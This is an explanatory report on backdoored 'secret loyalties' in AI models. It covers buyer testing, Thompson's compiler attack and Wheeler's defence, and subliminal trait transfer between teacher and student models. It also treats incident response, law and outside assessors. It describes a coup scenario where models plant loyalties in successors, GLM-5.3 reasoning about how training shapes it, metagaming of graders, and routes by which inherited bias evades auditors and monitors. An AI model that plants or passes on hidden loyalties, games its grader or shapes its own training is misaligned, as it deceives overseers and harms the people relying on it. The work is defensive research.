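A buyer can combine these checks in an order that puts the cheapest first:

1. Ask the supplier which model it started from, who provided the fine-tuning data and whether it trained on another model's answers. If the buyer has the weights, it should check their hash against the developer's and compare them with the original model. A supplier that refuses to name the original shouldn't get its model into any decision that could make someone rich.
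2. List the people and organisations that could profit from the model's work, and run matched tests for each of them. The tests should use the buyer's own documents, system prompt and languages. They should also vary details that ought to be irrelevant, such as where a customer is based. If the model consistently favours one name, stop using it for decisions involving that name until someone has explained why.
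3. Limit what the model can do, even if it passes. The hospitals' assistant needs to read tenders and draft recommendations. It doesn't need to send emails, change the scoring rules or see which bids staff have chosen for testing.
4. For decisions where a small bias would be costly, get a second opinion from an unrelated supplier's model.
5. Repeat the comparison of weights and the matched tests after every update.

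The amount of checking should depend on what the model is used for. A hospital that uses a model to tidy up meeting notes can probably stop after asking the supplier a few questions. A defence ministry that lets an agent write code for weapons systems should do everything on the list and insist on having the weights.

### When a second model helps

Suppose the hospitals give 100 close tenders to their assistant and to a model from another company. The assistant recommends Ostrand in 45, the other model recommends it in 30, and both recommend it in 22. That leaves 23 tenders where only the assistant chose Ostrand and eight where only the other model did. If the two models were equally likely to choose Ostrand in the tenders where just one of them did, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

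The split shows that the models treat Ostrand differently, but not which of them is biased. The second model might be loyal to a rival, or have less information about scanners. The hospitals should run the name-swapping test on both models. Meanwhile, staff can decide the 31 tenders on which the models disagree about Ostrand, which is much less work than judging all 100. The hospitals should give the second model only the bids, because it might defer to the assistant's recommendation if that were included.

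Checking one model with another works only if they don't share the fault, and models from different companies can share one. Both suppliers might have fine-tuned the same downloaded model or bought tenders from the same contractor. One might also have trained its model on the other's answers. CrowdStrike tested a version of Llama, an American model, that had been trained on R1's answers. It showed much the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. A buyer who used it to check R1's code might have taken their agreement as reassurance.

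Even a small chance of a common source matters. Let p be the chance that a model favours Ostrand, and c the chance that both models got whatever bias they have from the same source. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that both favour Ostrand is

cp + (1 − c)p².

With p at 5% and no common source, this is 0.25%. If c is 10%, it rises to about 0.7%. The buyer can reduce c by asking both suppliers which original models and data contractors they used, and whether they trained on other models' answers, though both suppliers may have collected the same web pages without knowing it.

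A second model is also little help if the problem is in the documents. A bid could contain hidden instructions that lead both models to recommend it, even if nobody has tampered with either model. A second model also can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, so it has to review code before the code runs.

If the hospitals can't find a model with a clearly separate history, they can remove the bidders' names, addresses and product codes before the assistant compares the bids. An assistant that can't tell which bid is Ostrand's can't favour it, though the specifications may still reveal which scanners are Ostrand's.

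## Keeping a loyalty out of the next model

The company will eventually replace the hospitals' assistant with a newer model, and it will probably use the old one to help build it. The old assistant might write practice tenders, grade the new model's answers or tidy the training code. If it favours Ostrand, its successor could end up favouring Ostrand too, long after the contractor who planted the loyalty has left. Programmers have known about a similar problem since at least 1984.

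### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions a computer can run. A compiler is itself a program, so somebody has to compile it too, usually with an earlier version of the same compiler. In a lecture accepting the Turing Award, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how an attacker could exploit this:

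1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it also inserts a second password that only the attacker knows. The password program's own source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the rule.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both rules into the result.
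3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler and deletes both rules from the source code.

From then on, the rigged compiler turns clean source code into another rigged compiler. An engineer can read every line of the password program and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried his altered compiler on an experimental victim and could log in with full privileges without a password. The victim didn't notice even after using a disassembler, a tool that turns binaries into a readable form, because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too. In a passage LeFebvre (1985) copied to a mailing list in *Trojan horses*, Thompson remarks that the compiler would just have a "bug" if nobody had altered it deliberately. A secret loyalty likewise differs from an accidental one in that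 someone planted it deliberately.

### Wheeler's comparison

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a defence that uses a second, independent compiler. Many programmers had assumed for years that no defence existed.

Let c(s) be the binary that compiler c produces from source code s. Suppose A is the suspect compiler and s is its published source code, so compiling s with A should reproduce A. The defender first compiles s with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, T(s), will not match A byte for byte, because T translates differently, but it should do the same job because it has the same source code. The defender therefore uses T(s) to compile s again. If A is honest,

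(T(s))(s) = A(s) = A,

down to the last bit. If A contains Thompson's rules and T doesn't, the two files will differ. T may have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't contain a trap for this particular compiler. The comparison shows only that A matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code.

The test depends on a compiler producing the same file every time from the same source code. Training a neural network normally isn't repeatable in this way. Random numbers set the order of the data and often the starting weights, and chips can add long lists of numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. These small differences grow as training continues. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a model to love owls, using the same procedure but different random seeds, which also determined which examples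 each copy saw. All eight copies named owls in every test answer, but when asked to continue a list of numbers, one gave a usable reply 1.5% of the time and another 96.5%.

A bigger problem would remain even if training were perfectly repeatable. An independent model used in place of the old assistant would write different practice tenders, so the successor would have different weights even if neither model had been tampered with. Two compilers that haven't been tampered with should eventually produce the same correct file, but there is no single correct set of practice tenders. The developer can only compare how the two successors behave and allow for chance.

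### The argument for persistence

Forethought's coup report applies Thompson's idea to AI companies. In its scenario, a chief executive orders an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the company sells loyal systems to the army. The army may test them carefully, but by then the models have had several generations to prepare. The decisive time to prevent the loyalty may therefore be long before the army gets involved.

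Each kind of help that a model gives its successor needs a different premise for this to work.

| What the old model does | What has to be true for the loyalty to pass on |
|---|---|
| Writes training examples | The loyalty affects the examples, visibly or otherwise, and the successor learns it from them. |
| Chooses or filters data | The available data contains examples that would teach the loyalty, and the old model tends to keep them. |
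| Grades answers | The successor's attempts differ in how they treat the principal, and the old model gives higher marks to the favourable ones. |
| Writes training code | The old model works out a change that would plant the loyalty and gets it past review. |

The first three could happen without any plan. A biased assistant may pass on its bias just by writing or grading tenders as it usually does. Writing code that plants a loyalty is much harder, because the model has to understand that it is helping to build a successor, want the successor to share its loyalty, and know how to make that happen.

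Models already do all four kinds of work, and they write most of the code at the leading companies. Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, says the Chinese company Z.ai used research agents to prepare the post-training of its model GLM-5.3. The agents turned patterns from real work into long practice tasks, and another agent acted as a judge. This is a vendor's account, but it suggests that AI agents now help decide what a new model practises. It doesn't show that they could control the whole process unnoticed, which is closer to what the coup scenario requires.

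The loyalty also has to survive every handover. If it passes to the next generation with probability q, and each handover is independent, it reaches the kth successor with probability

qᵏ.

If a loyalty has an 80% chance (q) of surviving each handover to the next model, it has only a 33% chance of lasting five generations. With q at 95%, the chance is 77%. An implanter who still works at the company can repair a failed handover, but a loyalty that has to survive on its own needs a very high q. It could also change as it is passed on, for example from a preference for Ostrand into one for expensive scanners.

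### Owls in the numbers

The best evidence that a model can pass on a trait without planning to comes from *Subliminal Learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues released in 2025 and later published in *Nature*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a student, another copy of the same original model, on those numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than it had before the training.

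The effect also worked through computer code and written reasoning, and it wasn't limited to owls. Kwon recounts in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a misaligned teacher made its student misaligned through written reasoning, even after the researchers had filtered out anything obviously misaligned.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training on owls moves the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ. The teacher's answers to number questions will change slightly as well, because the same weights produce them. If J describes how those answers respond to small changes in the weights, they change by about JΔ. When the student takes a small training step to imitate them, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply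 the two movements together:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and answers a number question with the first weight plus twice the second. Owl training moves the teacher's weights by (3, 1), which raises its answer by 5. To raise its own answer, the student changes its weights in proportion to (1, 2), and a small step might be (0.5, 1). Multiplying the matching parts of the two movements and adding the results gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. Because this is positive, the student has moved partly in the owl direction, even though it saw no text about owls. In a model with different starting weights, the same change in the answer could be unrelated to owls.

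The theorem guarantees less than the experiment might suggest. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers only the student's first small step near the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many steps. A teacher that has moved far from that point may pass on a smaller share of what it learned.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a model to love an animal shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and that a student trained on numbers the model generates learns a similar shift. In one model, instructions to love raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't produce a shift that could change the model's preferences, and the student didn't learn to like any of those animals.

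A secret loyalty such as "favour Ostrand when the bids are close and nobody is checking" has conditions attached, unlike a constant preference such as "love owls". If one constant shift can't reproduce those conditions, the hidden route may carry only a general fondness for Ostrand, which an auditor could find more easily than the original loyalty.

### How long the preference lasts

Vo and colleagues repeated the owl experiment through ten generations. Each student started as a copy of the same original model and was trained only on its predecessor's numbers. It then generated numbers to train the next student. The first teacher named owls in all its answers, the first generation of students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did so in 300 answers. After the first generation, each one kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's rate.

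The researchers had picked two of the three chains because those teachers produced a lot of usable numbers, so an average chain might do worse. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth generation didn't name owls once in 180 answers, but a probe built from the owl-loving teachers still detected the shift in the students' activations. An auditor who tested a successor under a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited preference.

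Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, take the same sensitivity as a sign that the effect is fragile. One of their students mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% without a system prompt. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. It would be unwise for developers to rely on avoiding adapters, though, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a preference to transfer while training all the weights of a small model.

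### If the successor has a new base

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference passed on when teacher and student were made from the same pre-trained model (the base model), or at least behaved very similarly. Attempts to pass it between unrelated models mostly failed. A developer might therefore hope to leave any hidden loyalty behind by pre-training an entirely new model.

Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the teacher and student had in common, using models with between 160 million and about a billion parameters. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparable student trained on ordinary numbers. The last column gives the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal among those students only.

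| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared base, but it is usually much weaker. A few pairs of models were exceptions, including one student with different starting weights whose preference rose by 61 points. Nobody knows how these results would change for models thousands of times larger.

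Many successors keep the same base model. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai credits post-training for the improvement. Because the two models share a base, training GLM-5.3 on examples written by GLM-5.2 would meet the condition for subliminal learning. A new version number doesn't show whether the base has changed, so the developer needs to know which base each model came from and which model wrote its training examples.

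Starting from a new base model also leaves the other routes open. Phantom Transfer showed that preferences can pass between different companies' models through ordinary sentences, and a loyal model could still grade unfairly or tamper with the code.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Developers often train one model to imitate another, a method called distillation. They also have models write synthetic data, such as practice questions with answers. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) mentions that an earlier model, GLM-4.5, learned to work as an agent partly through repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier versions. Those versions would normally share a base model.

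Whether a loyalty passes to the next model probably depends on how often it shows. If the old assistant recommends Ostrand in 45% of close tenders instead of 30%, the examples it writes will have the same skew, and a successor that imitates them well will pick up much the same habit, even without a hidden signal in the examples. CrowdStrike saw something similar in the version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which showed R1's biases.

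If a loyalty waits for a password that never comes up while the old model is writing examples, the examples contain nothing disloyal to imitate, so only a hidden signal could pass the loyalty on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists backdoors among the things that earlier researchers have transmitted subliminally, so this can happen. But that is weak evidence that a loyalty involving judgment would transfer, and most experiments on subliminal learning have tested whether a preference for an animal transfers. A useful next experiment would plant a password-activated loyalty in a teacher model, have it write ordinary synthetic data without the password, and then try the password on students trained on that data, some with the same base model as the teacher and some with different ones.

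Newer forms of distillation may make inheritance more likely. In the version Tang and colleagues tested, the student writes the text, the teacher gives its probability for every possible next word, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. This passed on preferences more consistently than training on numbers did, and with less training. A few hundred different texts had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A filter on the training text would check the student's own words, but the preference comes from the teacher's probabilities.

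Changing the data may not remove the signal either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared in the teacher's answers. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in their Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

Some defences change how the student is trained to stop it from learning an unwanted trait. In inoculation prompting, for example, the developer adds the instruction that caused the trait to the training examples, so that the student learns less of the trait from the examples themselves. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods of prevention require the developer to know the trait. They can therefore help a developer that already suspects Ostrand, but not one looking for an unknown principal.

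### Reasoning about future training in GLM-5.3

A model that deliberately passed on a loyalty would have to consider how its behaviour affects later models. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers this without being asked. Their report, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describes transcripts of standard tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. In some of them, the model reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so misbehaving now could make misbehaviour more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent to be in future and took that into account when deciding what to do.

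Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well throughout training, keep those goals and pursue them afterwards.

The transcripts don't show that anyone planted a loyalty in GLM-5.3, or identify a principal who would benefit. The model seemed to be protecting goals it apparently believed its developer wanted, and it reasoned where the researchers could read it. The habit also has a likely innocent cause. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to work out what will earn a high score. OpenAI has described similar "metagaming" in one of its models, which reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and what the test rewarded. A model that has learned to think about its grader might easily go on to think about how the grades will change it.

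The finding weakens one objection to the persistence argument, that current models wouldn't think about their effect on successors unless told to. But changing a successor is much harder than thinking about it, and the researchers didn't show that GLM-5.3 had changed any later model. They recommend looking for such reasoning throughout training instead of only in the finished model, and urge developers who find it to say so publicly.

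### Checks where a loyalty has to pass

A loyal assistant could help Ostrand in many ways, but it can affect its successor only through the process that produces the successor. Kwon therefore calls propagation a "predictable chokepoint" and recommends watching the training data, decisions about the successor's design, the saved weights, and the system prompts, constitutions and grading that shape the successor's behaviour.

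The developer can first have models with different bases share the work of writing the training examples. It can then try a looser version of Wheeler's comparison by training one small trial successor on tenders written by the old assistant and another on tenders written by an unrelated model, and counting how often each recommends Ostrand. It would need about 1,400 test tenders for each successor to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 35% from one of 30%. It should also repeat both training runs with several random seeds, since two successors can differ by chance. The trial successors should have the same base as the old assistant, because a different base might hide a preference that the real successor would inherit.

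This comparison lets the developer look for inherited bias without having to catch the old assistant doing anything wrong. An assistant that passes on its preference through ordinary examples takes no suspicious action, so monitoring the places on Kwon's list for tampering would miss the transfer.

Grading is easier to check directly. The developer can take answers the old assistant has graded, swap Ostrand's name with a rival's, and have the assistant grade them again. If answers consistently get higher marks when they favour Ostrand, the developer should not use those grades. An unrelated model can also grade a sample, and people can settle the cases where the two models disagree most.

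Human review is most useful for code and written instructions, because people can read them. To keep the work manageable, reviewers can check only the code changes that affect how the company selects data, calculates grades or saves weights. They need to see the actual changes as well as the model's summary, and software should flag sensitive changes by checking which files they touch. Otherwise a model with a secret loyalty could describe a change to the grading code as routine maintenance. People should also approve every edit to a constitution or system prompt. Human review is much less useful for a list of numbers or a table of word probabilities, because reviewers can't recognise anything in them.

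Developers will want models to do some of the monitoring too. Kwon warns that if a loyalty has already begun to spread, the monitors may share it, much as Thompson's compiler had rigged the disassembler. A monitor should therefore come from a different base model and shouldn't have learned from the suspect model's answers. An older model from before the suspected tampering might also work, even if it is less capable, if it is given simple tasks, such as checking whether a change affects the grading code.

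Kwon also suggests planting a loyalty in a model and giving that model access to a simulated training process to see what it tries to do. Researchers could run honest models through the same simulation for comparison, since they might also suggest different data or rewrite a grading rule. Researchers should then train the simulated successors and test them for the loyalty, in case the loyal model passed it on without the monitors noticing.

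## Laws, disclosure and what to do after a find

Suppose the name-swapping tests leave little doubt that the assistant favours Ostrand. Before the developer's engineers retrain it, somebody should copy everything that could show who planted the loyalty.

### The response, in order

The developer should save the weights, checkpoints, training data, grades, system prompts and access logs. It should record a hash of each file and give a full set of copies to someone outside the company, such as a law firm. Someone who did not help train the assistant should make the copies. The hospitals have evidence too, including the tenders, the assistant's recommendations and the dates of its updates. They should ask the developer in writing to keep the version they used.

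Next, the hospitals should have staff take over every tender in which Ostrand bids. The assistant may be advising many buyers at once, and every week of waiting costs them money. An investigator might object that this will warn the implanter, and the FBI did let Hanssen keep working while it watched him. As a compromise, staff could quietly make the decisions while the assistant goes on drafting recommendations that nobody follows.

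The developer should then tell its customers which versions had the bias, for how long, and which decisions it affected, even if it doesn't yet know who was responsible. Suppose the hospitals followed the assistant's advice in 400 close tenders. At a win rate of 45%, Ostrand would have won about 180 of them, compared with 120 at 30%. About 60 contracts probably went to the wrong bidder, but nobody can tell which 60, so staff would have to rescore all 180 with the names removed. The losing bidders should be told too, since they may have legal claims.

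Discovering a backdoor late can be far more expensive. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent whose backdoor goes unnoticed for nine months while the agent writes nearly all new American software. Companies and the government then have to rewrite years' worth of infrastructure because they can no longer tell safe code from poisoned code.

Punishment can only deter people from planting biases if investigators can trace who did it. To find whoever planted the bias, investigators should start from the stage of training where it entered and list everyone who could have changed anything there. A developer can search its own logs but can't demand a contractor's bank records, so it will need the police or a court once the evidence points to someone. Until then, few people should see the list, because most of the people on it will be innocent.

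Finally, the developer should examine related models, including any trained on the same contractor's data, built from an affected checkpoint, or taught or graded by the assistant. If the contractor also worked for other developers, those developers need a warning too.

### When the suspect runs the company

An engineer who suspects the chief executive should report the suspicion to a board member who holds no job in the company, rather than to a security chief who works for the chief executive. Ideally, an outside lawyer is present and someone trustworthy already has a copy of the evidence.

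Some boards are less independent than they seem. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A person with a complaint about the company's directors would have few independent directors to take it to, though the overlap is not a reason to suspect anyone.

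If the whole board may be involved, the engineer needs to report to a regulator or the police. If the suspect is a government agency, the report should go to a court, an inspector general or a legislative committee. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, which would make such a committee more useful.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning only in a rule for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. High-risk uses include hiring, marking exams and prioritising emergency patients. Buying scanners is not on the list, so the hospitals' assistant is probably exempt. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16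 months for most of these uses. Suppliers should check which date now applies to them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. A loyalty that could help someone seize power might well count as a systemic risk. The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as deaths, serious damage or breaches of fundamental rights, so a slight preference for Ostrand would hardly count as one.

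A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with Article 55. Its measures against insiders include background checks and inspecting training data for signs of tampering. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on 6,000 tenders would normally have no duties under Article 55. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would have them only if the fine-tuning used about a third as much computing power as the original training.

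Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies to subverting a model when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether it covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

The wording of both laws is open to interpretation. The Economic Espionage Act prohibits altering trade secrets without authorisation as well as stealing them. A spy who tampered with a company's secret weights could therefore be guilty under it, but one who only posted poisoned pages on the public web might not be.

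The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to exceed authorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people don't commit this offence just by using their permitted access for a forbidden purpose. That would help the contractor, who had permission to deliver tenders. The Act also prohibits sending information or code to intentionally cause "damage without authorization", which includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had full access to an employer's systems and used it to sabotage them. A prosecutor could argue that doctored tenders damage a model in a similar way, though the argument would be weaker if the chief executive had approved them. Fraud and bribery laws may be simpler to use against Ostrand,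 which paid a contractor to deceive its customers.

American procurement law also lets the Department of Defense exclude a supplier because of "supply chain risk", which the law defines partly as the risk that an adversary may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a system. A planted loyalty fits that definition well. In early 2026, however, the department applied the label to Anthropic after the company refused to drop its publicly stated limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during military operations, which Anthropic disputed in court, but they had not found a covert change in any model.

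### Promises and ways to check them

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. When Claude helps build other models, it should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and its overseers' intentions. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out goals that the model's instructions don't authorise, such as raising revenue for OpenAI. A loyalty to either company's chief executive would break these rules.

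A published model specification gives outsiders a standard to hold the model to, but a company that secretly broke its own rules could publish the same text. Banerjee and Aarne suggest "model spec attestation", a way for a developer to prove to users that it trained a model on a particular specification. The developer could still have trained the model on other things.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further and claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. The report covers this risk in less than a page, compared with about 12 pages on whether Anthropic's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only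 from the report itself, so they could not check the claim, which would require access to both training data and logs.

### What the outside assessors can see

Both companies have recently given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its four assessors. The table draws on the companies' announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the OpenAI terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI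 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it is assessing | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training |
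| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by examining models' internals | Models' internal activity |

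None of these descriptions mentions tampering by people. METR's work at Anthropic could include checking for it, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would examine "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Apollo's work at OpenAI might uncover a planted loyalty indirectly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, but an assessor could answer that without asking who supplied the data. The question also wouldn't cover a model that openly obeyed OpenAI's leaders while they misused it, because the model wouldn't be subverting its controls.

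The assessors also can't publish everything they find. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had affected the evidence. A report redacted in this way would warn a buyer if something was wrong, but it might not show which models or decisions were affected.

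OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models most likely to help build the next model. The Foundation board's safety committee will get the full report.

The rules on talking to staff are a bigger problem if the suspect is an executive. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer who knew that a director had ordered a secret change would have to report it elsewhere. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees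 and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, because METR has close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The point about access is hard to dispute, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic even when the company could have stopped it. Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, although it had the right to veto it. The assessors are therefore worth having, but a company that wanted to reassure buyers about tampering should explicitly add tampering to their remit and let any employee speak to them in private.

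### What governments could do, and whether to trust them

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise attacks on AI companies to test their defences. Intelligence staff would try to break into the companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a National Security Agency team exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could be compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.

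Poisoning a real training run could waste millions of dollars, so the attackers would work on copies, which would make the exercise less realistic. The government would classify the results, so the hospitals would not learn how their supplier had done. The exercises would also teach intelligence officers how to get into each company's training systems, and their government could use that knowledge to plant a loyalty itself. The company should log everything the attackers do, and someone outside the executive branch should see the results.

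Written guidance from NIST would be cheaper and carries less of this risk. Banerjee and Aarne want three levels of protection. The lowest would protect against teams of about ten people with up to $1 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with close to $1 billion. Companies could ignore the guidance, but buyers could require a particular level in their contracts. But budgets and staff numbers are a poor measure of the threat from a chief executive, who can order an exception without spending anything.

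They would also set up a centre where developers, cloud companies and security agencies share information about attacks. If one developer caught a contractor doctoring data, the others could check their own deliveries within days. Companies would need protection from competition law to share such details. The small company that built the hospitals' assistant probably wouldn't be a member. The agencies would also learn about weaknesses that nobody had fixed yet.

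Their last proposal is for government research agencies to hire three programme managers to fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and using untrusted models safely. Current tests are poor at finding narrow loyalties, so this may do the most good in the long run. But it won't help anyone choosing a model this year, and people planting loyalties could also use published research on how to hide them.

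A buyer can start using models from several suppliers immediately and check one against another. The buyer must then pay for more than one system, show confidential bids to more companies and have staff settle disagreements between the models. Forethought recommends that armies use several suppliers, together with a rule that no one person may direct enough AI systems to stage a coup.

Using models from several companies makes it harder for a government to plant a loyalty, because it would have to involve people at more than one company. But a government can pressure all its suppliers at once, for example by threatening to exclude them from contracts. A buyer that distrusts its own government could add a foreign model, though the company that made it will have to answer to its own government.
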